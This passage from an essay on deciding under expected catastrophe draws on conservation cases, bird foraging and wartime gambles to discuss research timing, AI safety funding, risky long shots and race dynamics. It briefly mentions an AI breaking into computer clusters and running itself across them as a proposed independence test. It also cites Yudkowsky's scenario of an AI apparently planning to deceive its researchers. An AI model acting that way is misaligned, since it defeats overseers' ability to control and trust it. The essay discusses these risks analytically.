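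This limit doesn't depend on how large the gains are. Suppose a pessimist agrees with the group about everything except the size of the gains, and thinks each is a hundredth as large because humanity is near the flat bottom of the success curve. Perfect knowledge is then worth only 0.016 points, but the pessimist should still study first unless the delay destroys more than 44% of the gains. Expecting catastrophe is not in itself a reason to skip the study or to use research to avoid acting.

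### What an imperfect study is worth

Real studies can give the wrong answer. The expected value of sample information is the same calculation for an imperfect study. *Value of sample information in dynamic, structurally uncertain resource systems* recommends comparing this value with the cost of collecting the data. Suppose a study of the problem's difficulty is right 80% of the time, whichever case is true. A "moderate" result raises the group's belief in the moderate case from 20% to 50%, so it chooses X. If the result is "hard", that belief falls to about 6% and the group chooses Y. On average the group gains 2.92 points, compared with 2 without the study, so the study is worth 0.92 points.

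| Accuracy of the study | Average gain with the study | Value of the study | Largest loss from delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.60 | 1.60 | 44% |
| 80% | 2.92 | 0.92 | 32% |
| 60% | 2.24 | 0.24 | 11% |
| 52% | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |

The last study, with 52% accuracy, provides a little information but is worth nothing because it can't change the decision. If m is the probability the group gives the moderate case, plan X adds 10m points on average and plan Y adds 2 − m, so X is better whenever m is above 2/11, or about 18.2%. Even if the study's answer is "hard", m falls only to 18.75%, so X is still the better plan.

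Exciting experiments can be worthless for the same reason. Suppose the group can test the central idea of plan X, and the test never succeeds if the problem is hard and succeeds 10% of the time if it is moderate. A success would raise the group's probability that the problem is moderate from 20% to 100%, but the group would have chosen X anyway. A failure would lower it to 18.4%, and X would still be best. If the test succeeded half the time in the moderate case, a failure would lower the probability to 11% and the group would switch to Y, so the experiment would be worth 0.7 points.

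Before paying for a study, a group can write down what it would do after each possible result. If it would do the same thing whatever the result, it doesn't need the study to make this decision. But this exercise covers only the plans already on the list, so it undervalues exploratory research that might produce a new one.

### How much conservationists spend on finding out

Ecologists have used these methods on real budgets and often find that perfect knowledge would improve their decisions only slightly. *Value of information in natural resource management* reports this result for the pink-footed goose, but warns against concluding that managers could stop monitoring. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) measures the gain from removing the remaining uncertainty, and managers' current decisions may already depend on regular counts.

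*Half of resources in threatened species conservation plans are allocated to research* (Buxton, Avery-Gomm and colleagues, 2020) examined the planned budgets for 2,328 species in the United States, New Zealand and New South Wales. On average, research and monitoring took up 50% of a species' budget. The share was 52% in the United States and New Zealand and 36% in New South Wales, where planners had told experts to include research only if a specific action depended on it. By contrast, one value-of-information study of koalas found that managers should spend no more than 1.7% of the budget on research.

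Species whose plans gave a larger share to research also did worse. Among American species that had declined in at least nine of 11 status reports, the median share was 70%. This doesn't prove that research caused the declines. Buxton and colleagues consider three explanations: managers may know least about the species in most trouble, they may be afraid to try anything drastic on them, or, more simply, a plan made up almost entirely of research does nothing about the threats.

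Research on the Florida scrub jay was useful because it helped planners decide how to protect the bird. The 1990 plan consisted entirely of research and monitoring. Genetic studies then found that the birds can rarely cross gaps between patches of habitat, so the new draft plan allocates most of the money to protecting and buying unbroken habitat, and less than 1% to further research.

The right amount of study also depends on how fast the opportunity to act is disappearing. The Wildlife Society describes a model, tested on the koala and a sea snail called the northern abalone, that calculates how long scientists should study before protecting habitat. When habitat is disappearing quickly, they should study for less time, and often they should start protecting it at once. *Timing of Protection of Critical Habitat Matters* gives the date by which protection for the abalone must begin, despite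 the remaining uncertainty, to avoid an unacceptable risk of extinction.

### The Christmas Island pipistrelle

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a 3.5-gram bat that lived only on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs how Australia lost it. The bat was still common in 1984, but surveys in 1994 and 1998 found a marked decline, and by 2005 the population had fallen by more than 80% from its 1994 level. Nobody knew exactly why, though invasive species and disease were the main suspected causes.

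In 2006 scientists urged the environment minister to capture the remaining bats and breed them in captivity while others looked for the cause of the decline. Martin and colleagues list four options the government had at that point. It could start breeding immediately, continue research that might help other species on the island even if the bat died out, openly decide to spend the money on species elsewhere, or put off the decision, which is in effect what it did.

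By January 2009 there may have been only 20 bats left, and researchers predicted they would be gone by June without an emergency capture. The minister recommended a trial on a similar species first, although people had known for 40 years how to keep such bats. The minister also set up an expert group in February. On 28 June the group recommended capture, and the government agreed on 1 July. In August the rescuers found a single bat and couldn't catch it. A detector picked up its last call on 26 August.

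Three more years of evidence only confirmed that the bat was dying out, which was already the reason for proposing to capture it. Finding the cause would have been valuable if it had led to a cure in time, but the researchers could have kept looking while the bats were safe in cages.

The orange-bellied parrot, also Australian, fared better. In March 2010 its recovery team, which included government officials and outside scientists, found that the parrot would probably disappear from the wild within three to five years. The team decided to strengthen the captive population and began within a day. It caught 21 more young birds in the next breeding season, and more than 170 parrots were in captivity by 2011. Re-establishing the parrot in the wild remained uncertain, because an earlier release of 264 captive-bred birds had failed to establish a population there.

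Martin and colleagues blame the difference mainly on leadership. The parrot's team had the knowledge and enough authority to act on it, while the people who knew the bats had to wait for senior officials. Unlike the bat's plan, the parrot's also specified actions to take in response to monitoring. We can't tell from two cases which of these mattered most, and some of those comparing them had worked on the rescues. Martin and colleagues concede that the bat may have been beyond saving, that giving up on it might have been the right choice, and that a brightly coloured parrot attracts help more easily than a tiny bat.

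Acting fast can also drive a species extinct. In 1924 government scientists in South Australia tried to capture the last 14 known toolache wallabies. They accidentally killed ten and released the other four, and the species was extinct by 1939. *Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation* (Brown, Tambyah and colleagues, 2022) therefore models when to take a whole population into captivity. This is an optimal stopping problem, because the manager has to decide when to stop waiting and take a step that they can't reverse.

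Each year, the manager in the model can keep protecting the animals in the wild or capture all of them. Protection has an unknown chance of success. The estimate starts at 50% and falls to 1 / (n + 2) after n years of failure, which is 20% after three years and 10% after eight. Capture has a 75% chance of success, and a captive population is worth two thirds as much as a wild one of the same size. Waiting gives protection another chance to work and lets the manager learn how fast the population is falling, but it leaves fewer animals to rescue.

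Brown and colleagues ran the model year by year on past data, using only what managers could have known at the time. The recommended capture date for the pipistrelle was six years before the count reached zero. If the last bat died in 2009, that was around 2003, three years before anyone proposed capture. For the vaquita, the Mexican porpoise, the date was 2006, 11 years before the attempt that ended when a female died. But for the northern hairy-nosed wombat it was 1985, the year the wild population began to recover thanks to protection in its habitat and changes in the environment. Capture would have carried an unnecessary one-in-four risk of losing the species.

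The values in the model are plausible guesses, so the exact dates mean little. Its more useful result is that no single population size can serve as the trigger. With a hundred animals, the best action depends on whether protection has just started or has failed for ten years. A government that monitors AI systems faces a similar choice when it decides in advance which test results would make it halt a project. It would do better to also consider how long other safeguards have been failing than to rely on one score alone.

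### When to stop looking

Some species are so hard to find that managers don't know whether any are left. In *When to stop managing or surveying cryptic threatened species*, Chadès, McDonald-Madden and colleagues (2008) worked out the best order of actions. Managers should first keep protecting the species without checking that it survives. As they become less confident that it does, they should move the money to surveys, and they should give up only once the surveys have lowered their confidence enough. The more valuable and threatened the species is relative to the cost of protecting it, the longer they should protect it without a sighting.

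Figures for Sumatran tigers show why this order makes sense. McDonald-Madden, Chades and colleagues estimated in *Should I Spread My Risk or Concentrate My Efforts* that a tiger population in one region had a 5.8% chance of dying out each year with protection and 10% without it. If tigers were present, a survey had a 78.2% chance of detecting them, while managers who weren't surveying had a 0.1% chance of noticing any.

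Suppose somebody saw tigers seven years ago, and managers have protected the area since without surveying it. They should still be about 66% confident that tigers live there, because seven years without a sighting is almost no evidence of absence if nobody was looking. One survey that finds no tigers lowers this to about 30%, and a second soon afterwards to about 8%. Two cheap, accurate surveys can therefore settle a question that decades of casual observation can't.

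*Researchers change focus on threatened species* (2008) quotes Chadès's rule that managers should probably give up on a site after seven or more years without finding the species. Hugh Possingham, who worked on the same model, thought Australians had given up too soon on the thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, and should have protected it from poison and shooting for at least another 20 years. The right delay depends on how hard the animal is to find and how much people value it, so the two statements don't quite conflict. Anyone who applies the seven-year figure to another problem is probably misusing it.

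In a newer model, from *Optimal Learning and Management of Threatened Species* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), managers learn the chances of detection and extinction as they survey, rather than knowing them in advance. Sometimes the species is more likely to live where nobody has ever found it than where somebody once did. An old sighting followed by years without another can mean that the animals there have died out, while the species may still live in a place that nobody has searched properly. Wang and colleagues applied the model to the Hainan gibbon, the world's rarest primate.

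A funder can reason the same way about an AI safety idea that has produced nothing in five years. If good ideas in that area normally show results within one year, the lack of results is strong evidence against this one. If they need ten years, or if nobody has seriously tried this idea, the lack of results is only weak evidence against it.

### Which questions would move forecasts of AI risk

A survey for tigers is useful because its result would change what managers believe. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions about AI whose answers would also change beliefs. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with an excellent record on general forecasting questions) about which events would substantially change their estimates of AI risk, and turned the answers into 75 questions.

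Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. They think a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and that it would raise their estimate to 30%, while its absence would lower it to 5%. Learning whether it happens would move their forecast by eight percentage points on average. A more dramatic event might raise the estimate to 50%, but if it has only a 1% chance of happening, learning whether it happens would move the forecast by just 0.8 points on average. People who pick questions by how alarming a "yes" would be will often ask about the second event.

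Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 if each event did or didn't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* summary reports that the average question from the interviews resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but eight people is very few, and they were predicting how they would change their minds. In August 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus opened ten of the study's AI risk questions to the public.

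The Forecasting Research Institute also ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why they disagreed. One reader of its report was confused about what a proposed test of an AI's independence would require. An AI that can break into secure computer clusters and run itself across them is far more alarming than one that passes an easier version of the test. If forecasters haven't agreed which version they mean, both sides can claim that the result supports them.

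In more recent conditional forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert thought an AI-caused mass catastrophe was five times as likely with rapid progress to 2030 as with slow progress. Knowing the speed of progress would therefore help predict the risk, but it wouldn't necessarily improve decisions. A funder whose best project is the same in both cases learns nothing useful by waiting to find out, just as the success that raised the research group's belief to 100% didn't change its plan. Finding out whether a particular safety method works on more capable systems may be more useful to people choosing projects, even if it changes forecasts of extinction less.

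### When to spend

Funders can also wait because they expect to use the money better later, and this can be right even in an emergency. People have cleared so much forest in South Australia's Mount Lofty Ranges and Paraguay's Atlantic Forest that many forest birds will slowly die out unless managers restore some of it in time. *Waiting can be an optimal conservation strategy, even in a crisis discipline* found that managers in both places should still delay spending substantially. Savings earn interest and managers learn, so later spending can achieve more. In both cases, waiting led to better results sooner than spending everything at the start.

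In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a similar model for donors who want artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well. AGI is roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. They tentatively concluded that donors as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. The group was then spending at most 3%. In most cases the best schedule did 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest.

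*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a donor whose money buys research and influence over how companies develop AI. Both have diminishing returns, so spending everything in one year is wasteful. Influence also gets more expensive as competition grows. The model includes a "fire alarm", a moment shortly before AGI when the donor learns exactly when it will arrive and wants to spend everything that is left. Donors can save more if they expect a clear alarm, but should spend faster if they think AGI might arrive without warning.

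The 2022 percentages are out of date because whether to spend now or wait depends heavily on when AGI will come. If savings grow by 7% a year and there is a 5% chance each year that AI makes safety spending useless, a dollar saved for a year is worth about $1.02 on average, so waiting is slightly better even if next year's projects are only as good as this year's. If that chance is 40%, the saved dollar is worth only 64 cents, and waiting is better only if next year's projects are more than one and a half times as good.

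A model's time steps also need to be short enough for the decision at hand. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model in which donors choose their spending once per decade, because yearly choices would make the calculation too hard. Ten-year steps are reasonable for planning over two centuries, but they can't help a donor who is deciding between 2027 and 2029.

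The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) studied a different timing question: when humanity should launch superintelligence. Considering only people who are already alive, and who will otherwise die of old age or disease, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many versions of his model, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. People who also care about future generations have much more to lose from a catastrophe and should accept less risk. The possible pause also matters to donors, because safety work that is ready when the pause begins could be unusually valuable.

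In 2014 Toby Ord argued that the best time to work on a danger depends on the kind of work. He thought people should leave much of the detailed work until the danger is close, because earlier they can't tell which details will matter. They should start early on work that sets a field's direction, improves their own skills or brings in more people, because its benefits build up over time. Suppose a researcher can spend a year either on their own project or on training a newcomer who will then do equally good work. If the danger is ten years away, the training leads to nine years of work in place of the one the researcher gave up. If it is 18 months away, the training leads to only six months of work, so the project is the better choice.

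### How deadlines remove slow projects

Some well-known forecasters now think very little time is left. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

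Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the increase and wouldn't be surprised if the true speed were between 1.3 and 3 times the old one. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of reaching that multiple by November at less than 4%. Simple extrapolations of several trends then put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

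The group's record is a reason for some caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had advanced at about 65% of the speed their earlier scenario had predicted, a figure they later revised to around 75%. The forecasters had said in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. They have been wrong in both directions, and the new forecast relies heavily on one estimate about one company. The forecast is still serious evidence, because several methods give similar dates.

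Ryan Greenblatt expects the most important decisions about AI to be spread over a much longer period, with 85% of the importance after 2028 and 60% after 2032. His estimate is about importance rather than when a particular system will arrive, but projects can use it as a longer forecast of when they need to be ready.

A project's lead time is how long it takes before it can affect the outcome. Its expected gain is the gain it would bring if ready in time, multiplied by the chance that it is. The table compares three invented projects that start now, under a long and a short forecast. The long forecast uses Greenblatt's shares. For the short one, suppose a reader of the November update thinks there is a 15% chance that the decisive period will be over by mid-2027, a 70% chance by 2029 and a 95% chance by 2033.

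| Project | Ready | Gain if in time | Expected gain, short forecast | Expected gain, long forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring of AI agents | Mid-2027 | 1 point | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Training programme for researchers | Start of 2029 | 2 points | 0.60 | 1.70 |
| New research institute | Start of 2033 | 6 points | 0.30 | 3.60 |

The two forecasts rank the projects in opposite orders. Under the short forecast, the institute would have to promise 17 points instead of six to match the monitoring project, and few slow projects could pass that test. Under the long one, the monitoring project comes last.

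Someone who isn't sure which forecast is right should average the expected gains. If they give each forecast an even chance, the institute still comes first, with an average of 1.95 points against 0.91 for monitoring. Monitoring becomes the better choice only if they are more than 83% confident in the short forecast. The institute's lead depends on how much it could achieve. If it would add only two points, it would average 0.65 points at even odds and come last. Before rejecting a slow project, a funder should therefore consider how much it could achieve if there is time for it.

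Short deadlines also affect whether the research group with plans X and Y should study first. Suppose both plans become useless once AI outperforms top experts, and the chance of this happening in the next year is 50%, which is in the middle of the forecast range. A year's delay would then eliminate half of the expected gains, which is more than the 44% limit. A two-month delay would eliminate only 11% if the risk is constant throughout the year.

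| What the group does | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Starts X at once and never checks | 2.0 points |
| Waits a year for a perfect answer | 1.8 points |
| Waits two months for an answer that is right 80% of the time | 2.6 points |
| Starts X at once while other people spend a year finding a perfect answer, then switches to Y if the problem is hard | 2.8 points |

When catastrophe is the expected outcome, a quick, imperfect study is better than a slow, perfect one, and starting the action while others study it is better still. This requires extra people, and it works only if the group can stop the action without having done lasting harm. A group that captured the last bats on an island, for example, couldn't simply reverse that a year later.

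## When a long shot is worth taking

A long shot has a small chance of a large gain, and some long shots make things worse when they fail. People who expect to lose have good reason to accept more of this risk than people who expect to win, but they can easily accept far too much.

Suppose an American football team is 30 points behind with eight minutes left. With short, safe passes, it will probably have time for one touchdown, or two with luck, but it needs at least four. Long passes usually fail, but they gain ground much faster. Suppose the safe style would make up 10 points on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8, and the risky style only 5 points, with a standard deviation of 15. If the results follow a bell curve, the safe style makes up all 30 points about 0.6% of the time and the risky style about 4.8%. Since a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one,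 the team should throw long, even though it will probably lose by more.

The success curve works in a similar way. Suppose a project is equally likely to add three bits to humanity's log-odds of survival or subtract three. If the chance of survival is 1%, it will rise to 7.5% or fall to 0.13%, for an average of 3.8%. With a starting chance of 50%, the average stays at 50%, and with a starting chance of 99%, it falls to about 96%. The same gamble is therefore good near the bottom of the curve and bad near the top. This assumes that the project can add as many bits as it can subtract, which isn't true of many desperate measures.

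### Hungry birds

A small bird in winter has to eat enough by dusk to survive the night. Under what biologists call the energy budget rule, a bird that expects to get enough should choose a steady source of food. If the average amount of food won't keep it alive, it should choose a more variable source, which might provide enough.

Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, gave four small songbirds repeated choices between a fixed number of millet seeds and an even chance of a larger or smaller number with the same average. Underfed birds preferred the variable reward in 19 of 20 experiments, and well-fed birds preferred the fixed one in 26 of 34. Birds whose food roughly matched their needs showed no clear preference in 16 of 30.

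The underfed birds were in a worse position than the rule assumes. At the rate Caraco fed them, they would have eaten about 270 seeds in the rest of the day, and they needed 602 to keep their weight. Perfect luck could at most have doubled their intake to 540. A bird can lose some weight and still survive the night, so the extra seeds might have helped. But the experiment doesn't show that the birds were working out their chances.

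Later experiments often failed to find the same switch. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) cites a count in which only 10 of 35 studies found it. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice* (2011), hungry or thirsty mice became more cautious instead of less. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025), rats avoided risk when food was easy to reach and were indifferent to it when food was further away, which only partly fits the rule.

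The logic of the rule is sounder than the evidence that animals follow it. Low reserves justify gambling only if the average result would leave the animal short of something it must have, and Houston and Rosenström warn against the common misreading that low reserves always justify it. Caraco noted that a hungry bird might do better to use less energy and keep avoiding risk. Slowing AI development is a similar option, because it gives people more time for the necessary safety work.

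### Leaders who expect to fall

A leader who expects to lose office over a failing war may escalate it, because only an unlikely victory would save the leader's career. Political scientists call this kind of desperate attempt to stay in power "gambling for resurrection". *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) studied how it can happen when voters know less about a war than their leader does. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) showed that it can happen even when everybody has the same information. In its model, a leader needs majority support, so the chance of staying in office follows an S-shaped curve as the result of the war improves. Leaders near the bottom of the curve prefer risk, and those near the top avoid it.

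The main example is Germany in the First World War. By the end of 1916 its leaders expected to lose a long war, and they feared that a peace without gains would bring revolution. On 9 January 1917 they decided on unrestricted submarine warfare, which might force Britain to negotiate but would probably bring the United States into the war. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong. They answered by asking where he expected Germany to be in the autumn if it hadn't used its submarines properly. They were pointing out how poor the alternatives were, but they gave him no reason to think the plan would work. The United States entered the war in April, and by the end of 1918 Germany had lost and its emperor had abdicated.

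One well-chosen case can't show how often leaders behave like this. Among national leaders between 1919 and 1992, those at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. Germany's leaders were already losing a war, so desperation may better explain why leaders escalate a conflict than why they start one.

The gamble also made more sense for Germany's leaders than for its population. The leaders expected to lose power after any disappointing peace, so a worse defeat would do them little further harm, but it could badly hurt everyone else. An AI safety organisation can make the same mistake if it assumes that humanity has no chance once its own plans fail. If other people's work still gives humanity a 5% chance of survival, a reckless plan puts that chance at risk.

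### The break-even rule

A simple rule shows how good a gamble has to be. Let p be humanity's chance of survival without it. The gamble succeeds with probability q, and then survival is certain. If it fails, it destroys a share h of the chance that humanity had, leaving (1 − h)p. The overall chance of survival with the gamble is:

q + (1 − q)(1 − h)p

The gamble is worth taking if this is greater than p. Collecting the terms that contain q gives q × (1 − (1 − h)p) > hp, and therefore:

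q > hp / (1 − (1 − h)p)

| Survival without the gamble | Break-even q if failure destroys 10% of that chance | If it destroys half | If it destroys all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11% | 20% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 50% |

A pessimist can therefore accept much weaker gambles than an optimist, as long as the pessimism is correct. If failure would halve the chance of survival, someone who puts that chance at 1% when it is really 20% will accept gambles about twenty times too weak. For example, they will think a gamble with a 1% chance of success raises the chance of survival from 1% to 1.5%, when it actually lowers it from 20% to about 11%.

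The table also shows why the damage from failure matters. If h is zero, the break-even chance is zero, and failure wastes only the money and time that could have gone to something better. A strange research idea that will probably lead nowhere is usually this kind of long shot. People who want to try unlikely things should look for ones that do little harm when they fail, because being wrong about p then does little damage.

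### Costs that are easy to miss

A gamble does most of its damage in the worlds that would have gone well. The researcher described earlier gives a 90% probability to a hard world with a 0.1% chance of survival, and 10% to an easier world with a 40% chance. The gamble that succeeds 1% of the time and otherwise halves the remaining chance would add about one percentage point to the chance of survival in the hard world but subtract about 19 in the easier one, so the overall chance would fall from 4.1% to 3.0%.

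If q and h are the same in both worlds, the researcher should put the average of 4.1% into the rule, which gives a break-even chance of 2.1%. Someone who uses only the more likely world will get 0.05%, which is about forty times too low. People who say humanity is "doomed anyway" usually make this mistake. They may be right about the most likely world, but they still have a lot to lose in the others.

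The rule also assumes that nothing is worse than extinction. Some people think a permanent, cruel dictatorship or a future full of suffering would be worse. If they're right, even someone who thinks survival is otherwise impossible can lose something by gambling. Suppose survival is worth 1, extinction 0 and such an outcome −1. For someone who puts survival at 1%, the same gamble adds about half a percentage point. If it also creates a 1% chance of the terrible outcome, that subtracts a full point, and the gamble isn't worth taking.

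Lost trust is another harm that is easy to miss. If people are caught lying to the public or breaking the law for the sake of AI safety, others will be less willing to listen to anyone in the field. A planner who counts only the direct damage might put h at 10% when it is really 50%. At a 20% chance of survival, the break-even chance would then be 11% instead of the 2.4% the planner calculated.

Yudkowsky has warned against rash schemes for similar reasons. His example is robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. A naive calculation counts the benefit to the poor but leaves out the harm to everyone who can no longer keep money safely in a bank. He argues that if good people lied whenever it seemed useful, nobody could trust them or work with them when a real opportunity came. He also thinks extreme acts wouldn't save the world, so people who commit them would give up their principles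 for nothing.

Yudkowsky thinks survival is extremely unlikely, which can make his position seem inconsistent. If the chance of survival is 0.01%, the rule would accept a gamble with just over one chance in 20,000 of success when failure would halve the remaining chance. But a gamble's real chance of success may be lower than it looks. Yudkowsky expects even a scheme that looks certain to work to have perhaps a 50% chance in practice. Nobody can reliably tell one chance in 20,000 from one in 20 million, so such a low threshold gives almost no protection against wishful thinking.

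A commenter on Ladish's proposal to "play to your outs" said that a plan that does enormous damage is easier to devise than one that solves the problem. Encouraging desperate thinking could therefore do more harm than good, even if most readers respond sensibly. Ladish replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The example isn't very reassuring, since the cult still killed more than a dozen people in Tokyo in 1995.

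### When anyone can act alone

Well-meaning groups take too many harmful gambles when any one member can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

Suppose an action would do more harm than good, and N people could each take it. Each estimates its value separately, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If each person has probability a of mistakenly judging the action good, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − a)^N. If the errors follow a bell curve and the net harm equals their standard deviation, a is about 16%. The chance that somebody acts is then 50% with four people and 97% with 20.

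Nobody in this model is selfish, and people underestimate the action's value as often as they overestimate it, but whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate. The person who takes a long shot against AI catastrophe will therefore tend to be whoever most overestimates its chance of success or most underestimates humanity's chance without it.

The same formula applies to anyone who can block a good plan alone, such as a country whose refusal would prevent a treaty. In that case, the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate.

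One remedy is to imagine, before acting, that everyone else in the same position has considered the action and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires when actions are good or bad equally often and their true values vary as much as the errors in people's estimates. If only one person could take the action, they should do so if their estimate of its value is above zero. If four people could take it, each should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. They could also share their reasons or hold a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in February 1975.

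One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends such people and observes that others often bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody from taking a risk. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote could include the public as well as those able to leak. That might have changed the result in Ellsberg's case. The objection is also weaker when the action can't be reversed. Other scientists can ignore a maverick's bad theory, but nobody could undo Thomas Austin's decision to import a few rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

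### "It will be built anyway"

Some people argue that if a dangerous technology is coming whatever they do, a careful group should build it before a careless one does. Anthropic has long made a similar argument for building advanced AI. It also divides its safety work between more and less hopeful scenarios.

In the break-even rule, p is now the chance of survival if the careful group stays out of the race. The gamble succeeds if the group finishes first, its system is safe, and it can use that system to stop others from causing a catastrophe. Joining may also speed up the race, so h is the share of the remaining chance of survival that the extra speed destroys if the gamble fails.

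Suppose careless companies are certain to build the technology if a careful group stays out, and the chance of survival would then be 5%. The careful group has a 30% chance of being first and a 20% chance of success if it is, so q is 6%. If h is one half, q only needs to exceed about 2.6% for joining to improve the odds, so the group should join. That would raise the chance of survival from 5% to about 8%.

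Now suppose that if the group stays out, there is a 20% chance that governments will stop the race for long enough to make survival 80% likely. The chance of survival without the group becomes 20%, and the group needs a q of 11% to justify joining. With the same 6%, joining would lower survival to about 15%. The argument for joining works only if the group is almost sure that nobody can stop the race, because with these numbers even a 9% chance of a successful halt makes joining a mistake.

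Supporters can reply that one more company barely affects a crowded race. If h is only 10%, joining would raise the chance of survival from 20% to 23%. A leading company can also study dangerous behaviour in the most capable systems and show governments which safety rules are practical. These advantages are real, and they are greatest for a group that joins when many others are already competing. But ten groups could each use this argument. If each destroyed a tenth of the remaining chance, only about 35% of the original chance would be left.

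The group also has to stay careful. In 2022 Yudkowsky imagined a company whose researchers find signs that its AI may be planning to deceive them. The managers carry on because the evidence isn't certain, rivals are close behind, and nobody could do anything about it if the pessimists were right. A company that joined the race because others would build the technology anyway, and with less care, can use the same excuse to skip a test or release a system early. Each time it does, it becomes less careful itself.

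Yudkowsky largely accepted that others would build it. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. But he thinks nobody knows how to build such a system safely, so he didn't conclude that a careful group should go first. In his view q is close to zero, so joining achieves nothing, whereas stopping might gain a year.

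The atomic bomb is a historical example. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, but at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he shared the idea with colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Germany surrendered before the bomb was ready, but the project continued, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan.

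Rotblat's decision may still have been reasonable, since he couldn't know how far the Germans had got and a German bomb would have been terrible. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong. But once others had taken up the project, it no longer depended on the fear that had persuaded him to start it.

### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

A forecast that a technology is inevitable can lead people to build it. Suppose two companies would both prefer that neither builds a dangerous system, but each thinks it is more careful than the other. The table shows each company's estimate of humanity's chance of survival.

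| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| The company holds back | 80% | 5% |
| The company builds | 30% | 10% |

If a company is sure that its rival will build, it should build too, because a 10% chance of survival is better than 5%. If it expects the rival to hold back, it should hold back too. Building is the better choice only if it is more than 91% sure that the rival will build. If both companies are 95% sure, they will both build, and each will think it was right about the other. If both are 80% sure, neither will build, and survival will be eight times as likely.

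Unlike the Paddocks' mistaken forecast about India, which could have come true because people gave up, this one comes true because people act on it.

Not every forecast of this kind is self-fulfilling. If one rival would build the system whatever anyone else did, saying so is accurate, and other companies can't change that by staying silent. AI companies compete for far more money than the microbiologists of 1974 did, so a voluntary pause would be harder to keep. But a forecaster can avoid some of the harm by giving two probabilities, one assuming each company acts alone and one assuming they reach an agreement that inspectors can check. A company that says it is racing only because of its rivals can test that claim by publicly offering to stop if they do.

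## What hopelessness does to judgement and effort

If expecting catastrophe makes people work less or think less clearly, they will achieve less than they assumed in their calculations. Psychologists have studied hopelessness since the 1960s, mostly with tasks much smaller than preventing extinction, and some of their best-known findings have not held up.

### From learned helplessness to learned control

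Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock Upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, gave dogs 64 electric shocks that they could not stop. A day later they put each dog in a box where it could end a shock by jumping over a barrier. Five of the eight dogs never escaped in ten trials, compared with one of eight dogs that had received no earlier shocks. The helpless dogs ran about at first, then stopped and took the shock in silence. Some of them crossed the barrier between trials, which shows that they were physically able to jump.

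Two simple explanations failed. If the dogs had merely got used to being shocked, a stronger shock should have made them move, but it made no clear difference. If they had learned a way of moving that got in the way of jumping, a drug that paralysed them during the first shocks should have protected them, but it didn't.

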